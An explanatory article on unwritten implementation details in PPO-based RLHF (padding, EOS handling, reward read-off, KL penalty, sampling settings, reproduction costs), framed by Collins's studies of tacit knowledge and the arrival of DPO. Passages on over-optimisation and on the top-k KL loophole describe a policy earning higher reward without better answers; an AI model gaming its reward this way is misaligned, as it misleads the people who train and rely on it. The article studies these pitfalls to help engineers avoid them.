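# Unwritten implementation know-how in PPO-based RLHF, and what simpler objectives such as DPO did to it

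## What is RLHF with PPO, and what counts as tacit know-how?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good result but cannot specify one. For example, nobody has a formula for a tactful reply or a useful summary, but most readers can say which of two they prefer. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful one. A newer component is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

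Early RLHF used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. PPO already had a record in other fields and its equations were public, but it was hard to get working on language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a report from Fudan University and ByteDance, described the training as "often resulting in repeated failure". It pointed to PPO's sensitivity to hyperparameters (the settings that engineers fix before a run) and to the high cost of trial and error, which made researchers hesitate to start. Much of the difficulty lay in details that the equations left open.

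### Three stages and one Reddit post

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned only to continue text. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about an Arizona senator, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Three stages of training turn such a model into one that answers the question and stops.

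In an invented example, a student posts four paragraphs on Reddit about a flatmate who eats her food. She has asked him twice to stop, but he is also the friend who found her the room, and she wonders whether to put a lock on her cupboard. The prompt is her post followed by a request for a short summary.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to many prompts of this sort, and the model trains to predict each successive token (a word or a piece of one) of those answers. The result is the SFT model. Zheng and colleagues trained on a million filtered examples, 400,000 of them single exchanges and the rest longer conversations, and went through the set twice. SFT shows the model one acceptable summary of the student's post, but not which of two summaries is better or what to avoid.

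The reward model supplies that information. The SFT model writes two summaries of the post:

- "My flatmate keeps eating my food although I've asked him twice to stop. He also got me the room. Should I lock my cupboard?"
- "I live with a friend and we have had some disagreements about food."

An annotator marks the longer one as better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair. Annotators compare instead of awarding marks out of ten because, as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains, people's values differ, and absolute scores from different people come out noisy and uncalibrated. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and open-source software for machine learning.)

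Engineers then take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, which they read off at the last token of the answer. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

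where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can read $\sigma$ of the difference as the probability, according to the model, that an annotator would pick $y_w$. If the reward model gives the detailed summary 1.2 and the vague one 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart in the direction the annotator chose. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 50 to every score would leave the loss exactly as it was, which means that a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

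Even a formula this short can be misprinted. Zheng and colleagues first give the loss without its minus sign, which appears only in the longer version that follows. Minimising the first version would train a reward model to favour the answers that people rejected. Anyone who knows the subject corrects the slip without noticing it, but a newcomer may lose a day to it.

A reward model also imperfectly predicts the preferences of the people who labelled its data. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where their English model and the annotators disagreed most. In one pair, the prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. Annotators preferred a reply that asked for more detail, but the reward model gave a higher score to a confident reply that contained inaccuracies. On Chinese prompts, the model tended to overrate longer answers that made up facts.

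The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model in training now goes by the name of the policy, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model. Training adjusts it so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, with a deduction for straying from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

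The first term is the average score of answers sampled from the policy $\pi$. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's. Implementations estimate it by computing $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for each sampled answer. The reference model only computes the probability of each token in these answers.

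Suppose the policy writes a 30-token summary of the student's post, and each token is on average one and a half times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The log-probabilities then differ by about 0.4 per token, or 12 over the whole summary. With $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is 0.6, which halves the reward of a summary that scored 1.2. Small differences per token can therefore add up to a large penalty, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is held to the reference model.

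Hugging Face warns that without a penalty, the policy can drift into gibberish that still earns high scores. The reward model was trained on ordinary answers, so its scores mean little for text unlike them. Zheng and colleagues add that the penalty also discourages the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering. If $\beta$ is too large, however, the policy barely changes from the SFT model.

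### One iteration of PPO, and the four models it needs

PPO pursues this objective by repeating one cycle, thousands of times in a long run.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. In their experiments Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 at a time.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The program compares the policy's token probabilities with those of the reference model and subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.
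4. The program estimates an advantage for every token, that is, how much better the token turned out than expected.
5. The program updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one, within a limit on how far any one update can go. It also updates the value head, the component that produced the expectations.

The cycle then starts again with fresh answers, because PPO learns only from what the current policy has just written.

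Step 4 is needed because the reward model returns one number for a whole summary, without showing which of the 30 tokens contributed to it. At every token, the value head predicts the reward still to come. If it predicts a final reward of 0.5 after "My flatmate keeps eating my food" and 0.9 after "although I've asked him twice to stop", the tokens in the second phrase get the credit, and the next update makes them more likely. If the value head predicts badly, the wrong tokens get the credit. The formula for advantages combines these predictions with the actual rewards, in a proportion that the engineer has to choose.

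Four models are therefore in memory at once. Zheng and colleagues started the policy and the reference model from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. They started the value model, a separate network, as a copy of the trained reward model. Only the policy and the value model learn, while the reference and reward models stay frozen and only return numbers. Training needs the reward model to supply the objective and the reference model to keep the policy close to its starting point. The value model could in principle be dropped, but the updates would be much noisier.

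Four networks of 7 billion parameters each total 28 billion, compared with 7 billion for fine-tuning, and two of the four also need memory for their updates. Some teams reduce this total. OpenAI paired a 175-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, according to Hugging Face, and a program can attach the value head to the policy as an extra output layer. Zheng and colleagues listed coordinating four models among the reasons the method was hard to run and harder to scale up.

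### Knowledge that the written account leaves out

Everything described so far has been in print for years, yet a person can master it and still fail to produce a working run. This is common in science, and sociologists and philosophers studied it long before language models existed.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the phenomenon its name. He wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of cyclists, who may ride well with no idea, or a wrong one, of how they keep their balance. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension* and is quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*. Polanyi thought such knowledge was partly describable. He accepted that studies of a skilled movement can identify some of its parts and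 help with training, but said that a learner who has practised every part must still discover the knack of combining them. Similarly, he noted that medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students who have not learned to apply it at the bedside.

The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratory science. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. The case suited him because success was easy to judge by whether the laser produced a beam.

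Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. He noted that it was still possible, since someone might reinvent the device. Laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired staff from it. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved people moving for an extended stay. He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

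Scientists withheld some know-how deliberately. One at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In other cases, the experts themselves did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of a pair of electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A second laboratory found this impossibly difficult. A third filed the shapes roughly from templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

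The opposite happened with the wiring, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The circuit diagram was correct but did not show the length of the wire. Builders who worked from it naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead up to the electrode too long and its inductance too high for the device to lase. Builders who had visited a working laboratory made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

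Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge more broadly than Polanyi had. The definition covers whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but which "cannot be, or has not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions, so it includes knowledge that somebody could write down but hasn't. In the sense that suits RLHF, tacit know-how is knowledge that a person needs to make a method work and that the published description does not convey, for whatever reason. Codification turns this knowledge into text, code or a formula that others can use without the original team.

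### Omitted details, code-only details and diagnostic judgement

This broad definition covers kinds of know-how that differ greatly in what happens when someone tries to write them down, and for RLHF it is useful to distinguish three of them.

Omitted details are choices that the original team knew about and could have stated in a sentence. Authors leave them out for lack of space, out of competitive caution, or because they take them for granted. For example, a paper has to state its learning rates, which set the size of each update, if anyone is to repeat the work. Zheng and colleagues report 5e-7 for the policy and 1.65e-6 for the value model, more than three times as high. PPO's equations don't determine either number or the ratio between them. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier research on reinforcement learning in general, which found that papers usually omit many high-level and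 low-level design decisions that turn out to be crucial.

Other choices exist only as lines in a program. For instance, any RLHF code has to do something with the empty positions after a short answer, even if its author never thought of this as a decision. Collins calls the laboratory equivalent unrecognised knowledge. An experimenter does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. In reinforcement learning, such choices can have a large effect. Zheng and colleagues cite work which found that much of PPO's apparent advantage may come from small modifications in the code, not from the algorithm as its inventors described it.

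Unlike a TEA laser, which a laboratory could not post to Bath, a program can be shared, and anyone who runs it copies even the choices its writers didn't recognise. It is not clear whether outsiders had such a program for RLHF. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues complained of "the absence of open-source implementations", although OpenAI had released RLHF code in 2019 and Hugging Face could list three active public libraries by late 2022. They probably meant that there was no open code that reliably improved a chat model, which is a much stricter requirement than code that runs.

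Diagnostic judgement is the ability to tell whether a run in progress is healthy and, if not, what to change. Someone building a TEA laser hardly needed it to know whether the laser worked, since the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. RLHF has no such visible sign of success. In one run with an ordinary PPO implementation, Zheng and colleagues watched the training losses converge smoothly while the reward climbed, yet neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers any better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that earned high scores. When scores rise while answers get worse, practitioners call it over-optimisation. The same team found that a reward model trained for 200 steps ranked pairs of answers about as accurately as one trained on the whole dataset, but gave unsatisfactory results when they used it to start PPO.

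Some of this judgement can be put in writing. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching the average length of the answers, the KL divergence from the reference model, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own next token. In their collapsed runs, the answers grew longer and perplexity fell. This advice helps newcomers, but they still have to judge how much longer is too long, and whether to respond by raising $\beta$, retraining the reward model or stopping.

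Collins's study of sapphire crystals shows what a written account can leave out. For some twenty years a Moscow group had reported that sapphire loses very little energy when it vibrates, and until the summer of 1999 no Western laboratory could match its figures. Physicists in Glasgow matched them after working beside one of the Russians. The written account mentioned that the thread holding the crystal needed a film of grease. An experienced member of the Glasgow team could judge the right amount by looking at the band it left on the crystal, but he could not put that amount into words.

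A piece of know-how can move from one of these kinds to another. A line of code that nobody had thought about becomes an omitted detail when someone notices that it matters, and it stops being tacit when someone publishes it.

### The claim about DPO

Collins lists several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. Scientists may talk to one another more, or come to understand what they had been doing by habit. Or somebody may package the procedure as a "turnkey" method, which users can apply without the skill it once required. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, looks like a turnkey method for RLHF. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs with a single loss that takes a few lines of code. This removes the separate reward model, the value head and sampling during training, along with many places where a PPO run can fail. Many people therefore conclude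 that DPO and its successors put RLHF into a form that anybody could copy, and so largely removed a barrier created by unwritten know-how.

DPO's short loss is not enough to support the conclusion. DPO still starts from an SFT model and needs a reference model and a $\beta$, so some of the old know-how may still be needed in new places, such as the choice of preference pairs. A recipe that anyone can follow is also less useful if it leads to a weaker model than PPO specialists could produce.

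It is also not obvious that a lack of know-how was what held outsiders back. Hugging Face estimated in 2022 that most applications needed about 50,000 preference labels, which alone cost more than academic labs could probably afford, and DPO's shorter loss function does not reduce that cost. Three years after DPO, Lambert, whose book has a chapter on it, still considers it impossible for any book to give an exact recipe for a specific need. He points to the companies that sell RLHF training as a service, in an industry worth millions of dollars. Their business suggests that DPO did not reduce all of RLHF to a few lines that anyone could run, though they may mostly be selling data and computing power.

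## What did the first RLHF papers leave out, and what did it cost to fill the gaps?

Before ChatGPT, outsiders who wanted to train a language model with RLHF learned about it mainly from four papers, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. All four clearly explain the objective and the order of the stages. They give less help with getting the PPO stage to run, and the material that came with them varied a great deal.

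### What readers could download

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a given style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They released training code, some of their human labels and several fine-tuned models. The code worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, and covered only the simpler setup, in which annotators finish labelling before the reinforcement learning starts. On Reddit summaries, the team had done better by collecting new labels throughout the run, and annotators preferred that version to the simpler one 71% of the time.

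Ziegler and colleagues state the learning rates, the batch sizes and the number of passes over each batch, then mention "default values for the other parameters". These are the defaults of PPO2, a program OpenAI published in 2017, so readers had to look them up there. The paper's printed loss for the reward model is missing its minus sign, a mistake Zheng and colleagues also made four years later.

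*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's next paper, kept to Reddit posts but moved up to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, along with code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models but not for training them. An appendix gives the KL coefficient (0.05), the batch sizes, the learning rates and the length of training (a million sampled summaries). The learning rates for PPO came from "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation", which is hard for anyone else to repeat. The paragraph on PPO does not give the limits on each update or the weight of the value head's loss.

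Collecting the comparisons took a good deal of know-how. In the 2019 project, annotators and researchers had disagreed about what makes a good summary, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and fired the weakest performers. By the end, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Anyone who downloads the comparisons benefits from this work without having to learn how to do it.

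With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to a wide range of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Outsiders could match these numbers but could not get the prompts, most of which OpenAI's customers had typed into its web interface.

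Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic released the helpfulness data from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies, and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. They hoped that releasing such data would become standard practice. They also retrained their models about once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new versions, which significantly improved the results. The released data preserve some of what this process produced, but another group would need its own crowdworkers and weekly retraining to repeat it.

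Outsiders could get good preference data from 2020 onwards, but they had to go back to the 2019 code for OpenAI's version of the PPO training loop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 summarisation project from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and pointed to the 2019 training script for how it rescales rewards and advantages.

### A square root, a set of prompts and a missing ending

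Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 details that their reproduction depended on. They could read some from OpenAI's code but had to infer others.

One concerns the layer that outputs the reward model's score, which starts from random weights. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the distribution of these weights as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model, and OpenAI's code draws them with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The formula may well be right, because statisticians usually write the variance in that position, and the variance is $1/(d+1)$. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier attempt to reproduce OpenAI's work, lists it as a typo, and so do Huang and colleagues. The functions that programmers use to draw random weights usually take the standard deviation, so copying the formula into a program would make the weights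 too small. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 2,048, the standard deviation would be 0.0005 instead of about 0.022, or 45 times smaller.

The training prompts caused a different problem. PPO training ran for a million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one sampled summary. Stiennon and colleagues explained in their first appendix that they used a set of 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which doesn't need reference summaries. After they held out about 5% for validation, a million episodes would make between three and four passes through the set. Huang and colleagues worked from a smaller set of 116,722 posts and made what they called "an educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through it repeatedly, which would make about eight and a half passes. They were right about reuse, but the reproduction apparently reused the wrong posts. Some of the know-how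 that outsiders had to reconstruct was already in print, but they had missed it.

No similar evidence seems to have settled how training handled summaries that never ended. A model finishes an answer by producing an end-of-sequence token, and the reward model learned to give its score at that token. If a summary reaches the length limit without one, its score is meaningless. Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended properly within the limit, and concluded that something in training must have taught it to do so. They suspected that OpenAI gave unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, because its 2019 project had penalised continuations without a full stop in the right place. They could learn from the inference code how the finished model behaved, but not which penalty had produced that behaviour.

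Even the released code was open to different readings. In October 2023, Hugging Face reported, with Shengyi Huang as lead author, that OpenAI's 2020 program stops generating at an EOS token. Five months later, Huang and colleagues, again with Huang as lead author, reported that it continues to the length limit and then discards everything after the token. Both methods produce the same final summary, but anyone reimplementing the training loop has to choose one.

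### Running the 2019 code in 2023

In 2023, Hugging Face's engineers set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 results. They wanted their program to produce the same learning curves as OpenAI's, since a close match would show that they had missed nothing important. To make the comparison, they had to get the original program to run.

Some of OpenAI's data was missing or corrupted, so the engineers substituted similar datasets and warned that the change might affect the results. Finding suitable hardware was harder. OpenAI's program splits each batch of text over eight graphics processors (GPUs) and runs out of memory on a single one. It relies on an old version of Google's TensorFlow library, which ruled out Nvidia's newer A100 processors. Eight of the older V100s with 16 gigabytes of memory each were too small. That left eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon's cloud service rented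 out, and only in one type of machine.

Amazon charged $31.212 an hour for the eight-GPU machine. A training run on summarisation took almost four days, partly because the GPUs were working at only about 30% of their capacity, so each run cost about $3,000. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues had needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which would have cost around $30,000 at the same rate.

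The $3,000 did not buy a working model. The reward rose during Hugging Face's summarisation run, but the policy did not learn the behaviour Ziegler and colleagues had described, copying useful sentences from a post and skipping the irrelevant opening. It had overfitted in some way. The engineers called the training "brittle" and left summarisation out of the reproduction, although their program matched OpenAI's learning curves on the simpler style tasks.

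A failure like this could have many causes, such as the substitute data, an unlucky random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), or a bug. Testing each one took another four days and $3,000, so a team with one machine could test about seven in a month, for some $21,000. A large company could easily afford that, but few doctoral students could. Huang's team later trained models of three sizes, each with four different seeds, on Hugging Face's own cluster of newer processors.

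### Earlier warnings from games and robots

People who worked on reinforcement learning for games and robots, where researchers had first tried learning from human feedback, already knew all of this. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, and found that much of PPO's advantage came from its code. *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) followed with a large-scale study of the family of algorithms to which PPO belongs. In March 2022, the same month OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, Shengyi Huang and four co-authors published *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, the checklist that became the model for the 2023 Hugging Face post.

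Some of the choices these researchers studied had passed directly into RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues took their "default values" from PPO2, and Hugging Face traced the 2019 code's limit on how far the value head's predictions can move in an update to the same program. Huang and colleagues name all three of the earlier works as sources for the rescaling of advantages. A specialist in reinforcement learning would have used both techniques without thinking, but someone who came from language modelling had little reason to know about either. This is a large part of why the RLHF papers seemed incomplete to some readers and not to others.

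The older checklists could not cover choices that arise only with text, such as how to score a summary that never ends. Somebody had to work those out separately, and much of this fell to Shengyi Huang, the lead author of the 2022 checklist, the 2023 post and the 2024 reproduction. As with Collins's lasers, the know-how seems to have travelled with a person who already had it, here from one field to another. When Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) presented the Hugging Face post at a machine-learning conference, they still described its details as "often overlooked".

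### Why open reproduction took more than three years

OpenAI published its summarisation paper in September 2020 and found that larger models gained more from the training. Huang and colleagues announced the first open reproduction of this scaling behaviour in March 2024, three and a half years later. Their claim to be first needs some qualification, because Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) had claimed in *trlX*, in December 2023, the "first known open-source replications" of several RLHF papers, including OpenAI's summarisation paper. They trained models of up to 20 billion parameters.

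Neither team repeated the original experiment exactly. Havrilla and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.005, a tenth of OpenAI's value, and asked people to compare each trained model with the SFT model it started from. Huang and colleagues kept OpenAI's coefficient and its comparison with human-written summaries, but used GPT-3.5 as the judge. If the trlX version counts as a replication, the lag is three months shorter.

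Lack of know-how was only one of the obstacles during those years. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, probably few people outside the large laboratories had much reason to want an RLHF pipeline. The trlX paper came out about a year after ChatGPT, and the 2024 reproduction about sixteen months after it. Suitable base models were also scarce at first. Reproducing a scaling result requires the same kind of model in several sizes, and both teams used Pythia, an open family from 2023. But Meta's OPT family had been available in several sizes since 2022, so a shortage of models explains the early part of the delay better than the later part.

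Havrilla and colleagues blamed a lack of open training software and datasets for holding back academic research. For summarisation, the datasets can't have been the problem, because OpenAI had released the comparisons in 2020. The lack of software is a more plausible cause, although Havrilla and colleagues date TRL, a library that re-implemented the 2019 method for training models to write with positive sentiment, to as early as 2019. An outsider could therefore get a small version running almost at once. But Leandro von Werra, who created TRL, was one of the three people still working out what OpenAI's code did in 2023.

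Huang and colleagues gave three reasons why InstructGPT had been difficult to reproduce: the many subtle details, the difficulty of judging open-ended answers, and the long training runs. They chose summarisation to ease the last two, because summaries are short and bad ones are fairly easy to spot, but they still needed their long list of details. People who have spent months compiling such a list may overrate its importance, and Huang and colleagues also had far better hardware than the V100s of 2023. Missing know-how probably delayed outsiders by about a year after ChatGPT. It is hard to blame it for the two years before, when hardly anyone seems to have been trying.

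## Which sampling and token settings does a PPO run depend on?

Many of the details on Huang and colleagues' list have little to do with reinforcement learning itself, and concern how a program pads short texts, where it reads off a score and how it picks the next token. A mistake in one of them seldom stops a run, but produces a worse model with no error message. In the slides for the course that accompanies his book, Lambert rates silent mistakes like these, such as wrong masking, as harder to deal with than errors in the mathematics.

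### Padding, and the model that never stops

A GPU handles a batch of texts as a rectangular table with one row per text, so every row must be the same length. If the student's post takes up 300 tokens and the table is 512 wide, the program has to fill the other 212 places with padding. Engineers pretrained GPT-2 on documents joined end to end, with an EOS token between them, and cut into chunks of equal length. This required no padding, so GPT-2 has no padding token. A common shortcut is to pad with the existing EOS token.

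Using the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as padding causes problems during supervised fine-tuning. The training code leaves padding out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it, and it identifies padding by token ID. If padding and EOS share an ID, the code also leaves out the real EOS token at the end of each example summary, so the model is never trained to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing summary text without end, which worsens RLHF's tendency towards long answers.

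The training loss doesn't show this fault because it excludes the positions where the fault would appear. Someone has to read the output and notice that answers run to the length limit. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for users of its TRL library, advises inspecting what the model generates, because bad settings are hard to see in the metrics and obvious in the text. Yet the FAQ's own recommended settings use the EOS token as padding.

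OpenAI's 2019 code avoided the problem by padding with a number outside the model's vocabulary. Huang and colleagues added a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries. They suspect that any special token would work as the ending if it appeared at the end of every training example.

### Left, right and the position of "usually"

Padding also has to go on the correct side. Huang and colleagues pad on the right when training on finished text, but they pad prompts on the left for generation. The model adds each new token at the end of the row, so with padding on the right, the answer to a short prompt would start after the padding instead of directly after the prompt.

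Left padding also creates a problem with token positions. The model receives a number for each token's position in the text, and its predictions depend on that number. Hugging Face's 2023 post uses the phrase "usually, he would", which GPT-2 splits into four tokens: 23073 for "usually", 11 for the comma, 339 for "he" and 561 for "would". Suppose the prompt is "usually", padded to three tokens, and the rest is the answer. The positions should then be as follows.

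| Layout | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 code | 23073, pad, pad, 11, 339, 561 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Left padding, corrected | pad, pad, 23073, 11, 339, 561 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Left padding, uncorrected | pad, pad, 23073, 11, 339, 561 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Each token's position is the number of real tokens before it, so "usually" gets 0 and "would" gets 3 in both correct layouts. Hugging Face's left-padded version gave the same predictions for the real tokens as OpenAI's, apart from rounding. Without the correction, "usually" would be at position 2, and the student's 300-token post would begin at position 212. The probability of the same summary of the same post would then depend on how much padding came before the post.

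The correction can also be applied twice. The text-generation function in Hugging Face's general-purpose library already shifts the positions, and the engineers noted in a code comment that generation "collapsed" when they also supplied their own. They do supply positions when the program later computes the probabilities of a finished answer, so someone who treats the two steps alike will get one of them wrong.

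The reward model trains on right-padded text but has to score left-padded text during PPO. This mismatch turned out to be harmless, and Huang and colleagues found that it changed the average score by about 0.0005 for their 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### One valid score per answer

The reward model produces a number at every token, although the program uses only one of them. Huang and colleagues printed the scores that a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave to a summary from a policy of the same size. The table has the scores for two tokens near the beginning and for the last five:

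| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| for | −7.04 |
| 15 | −6.57 |
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 is meaningful, because the loss that trained the reward model compared scores only at the EOS token. Annotators' preferences never directly shaped the other scores, which were almost always negative in every summary and with every reward model that the team examined. A program that reads the score one token early gets 0.24 for this summary, and one that reads it two tokens early gets −1.83, both of which look like plausible rewards.

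Padding with EOS would cause this error. Huang and colleagues' program finds the score by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. If EOS is also the padding token, the first match is the EOS token itself, so the program reads the score at the question mark before it.

The token at which the reward model's score is read matters less than using the same position in reward model training and in PPO. In 2023, Hugging Face read OpenAI's summarisation code as taking the score just before the EOS token, while Huang and colleagues take it at the EOS token. They also cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that OpenAI's newer systems read the score at a token reserved for the purpose.

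### The EOS trick

An unfinished summary has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed reward of −1, which they call the EOS trick. It follows OpenAI's 2019 project, in which Ziegler and colleagues looked for a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens of a continuation and cut the text there. They called this a crude approximation to the end of a sentence.

A score of −1 for an unfinished summary is a punishment only if finished summaries score higher. Huang and colleagues print several summaries of one Reddit post, with scores from their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The SFT model's finished summary scored −3.4, and a person's summary scored −1.7. If that reward model had been used in training, a policy could have earned more on this post by never finishing. The PPO policy's summary scored 2.9, so by the end of training, finishing would have earned more. A lower constant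 such as −10 would make finishing the better choice on nearly every post, but a few rewards that extreme could obscure the differences between finished summaries.

According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, TRL subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of an unfinished answer instead of replacing the score. With a penalty of 1, an answer that breaks off at a token scored −6.57 gets −7.57, and one that breaks off at a token scored 0.24 gets −0.76. The reward therefore still depends on a meaningless score. The difference between the two rules may be small in practice, because scores away from the EOS token are nearly always low.

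The trick also keeps answers short, because a policy must finish within the limit to earn a proper reward. OpenAI's limit was 48 tokens, the length of the longest human-written summary in its filtered data. Huang and colleagues needed 53, because their models split the same text into slightly more tokens. Annotators had compared summaries of up to 169 tokens, and the ones they chose were a little longer than the ones they rejected, with medians of 32 and 30 tokens. Without the limit, a policy might have earned higher scores by writing more, and the comparison with short human summaries would have been less fair.

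### Sampling past the end

OpenAI's 2019 program always generated the same number of tokens, even if the policy produced an EOS token before reaching that length. Huang and colleagues did the same, generating 53 tokens. Every answer in a batch then has the same length, but after the EOS token the policy starts on something new, because EOS separated unrelated documents in pretraining. The program has to replace this extra text with padding before the reward model scores the answer. Otherwise, the last token in the row may come from text that has nothing to do with the prompt.

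Engineers who wanted to copy OpenAI's practice of generating past EOS found that Hugging Face's tools stopped at EOS by default. Passing in new generation options with the EOS setting switched off had no effect, because the model's stored options overrode them. They had to change the stored options instead. Stopping at EOS takes less computation, so generating past it mattered mainly to people who wanted to match OpenAI's learning curves.

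### Top-k, top-p and temperature

Chatbots often use top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most likely next tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both make strange words less likely. OpenAI's 2019 code switched both off and sampled from the whole vocabulary.

Hugging Face's FAQ explains that sampling only from a shortlist of likely tokens can make the KL penalty negative, which turns it into a bonus. For example, say top-k sampling uses $k=2$ and the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.45 each. The policy learns to give them 0.25 each and to spread the remaining half thinly over thousands of others. Those two are still the most likely, so the sampler always picks one of them, and each pick adds $\log(0.25/0.45)$, or about −0.59, to the KL estimate. If this happens at every token of a 30-token summary,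 the total is −17.6. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, this adds 0.88 to the policy's reward without improving the summary.

A minimum answer length opens a similar loophole. The sampler can't pick EOS until the answer reaches the minimum, so the policy can shift probability onto EOS without ending the answer early. This lowers the probability of the words it writes, and with it the KL penalty. The FAQ says EOS becomes less likely, but that would raise the penalty. Hugging Face is still right to advise setting no minimum, turning off the shortlists, and rechecking these settings whenever the logged KL turns negative.

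Temperature causes a less visible error. A language model produces a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which would change the probabilities of two tokens from 80% and 20% to 88% and 12%.

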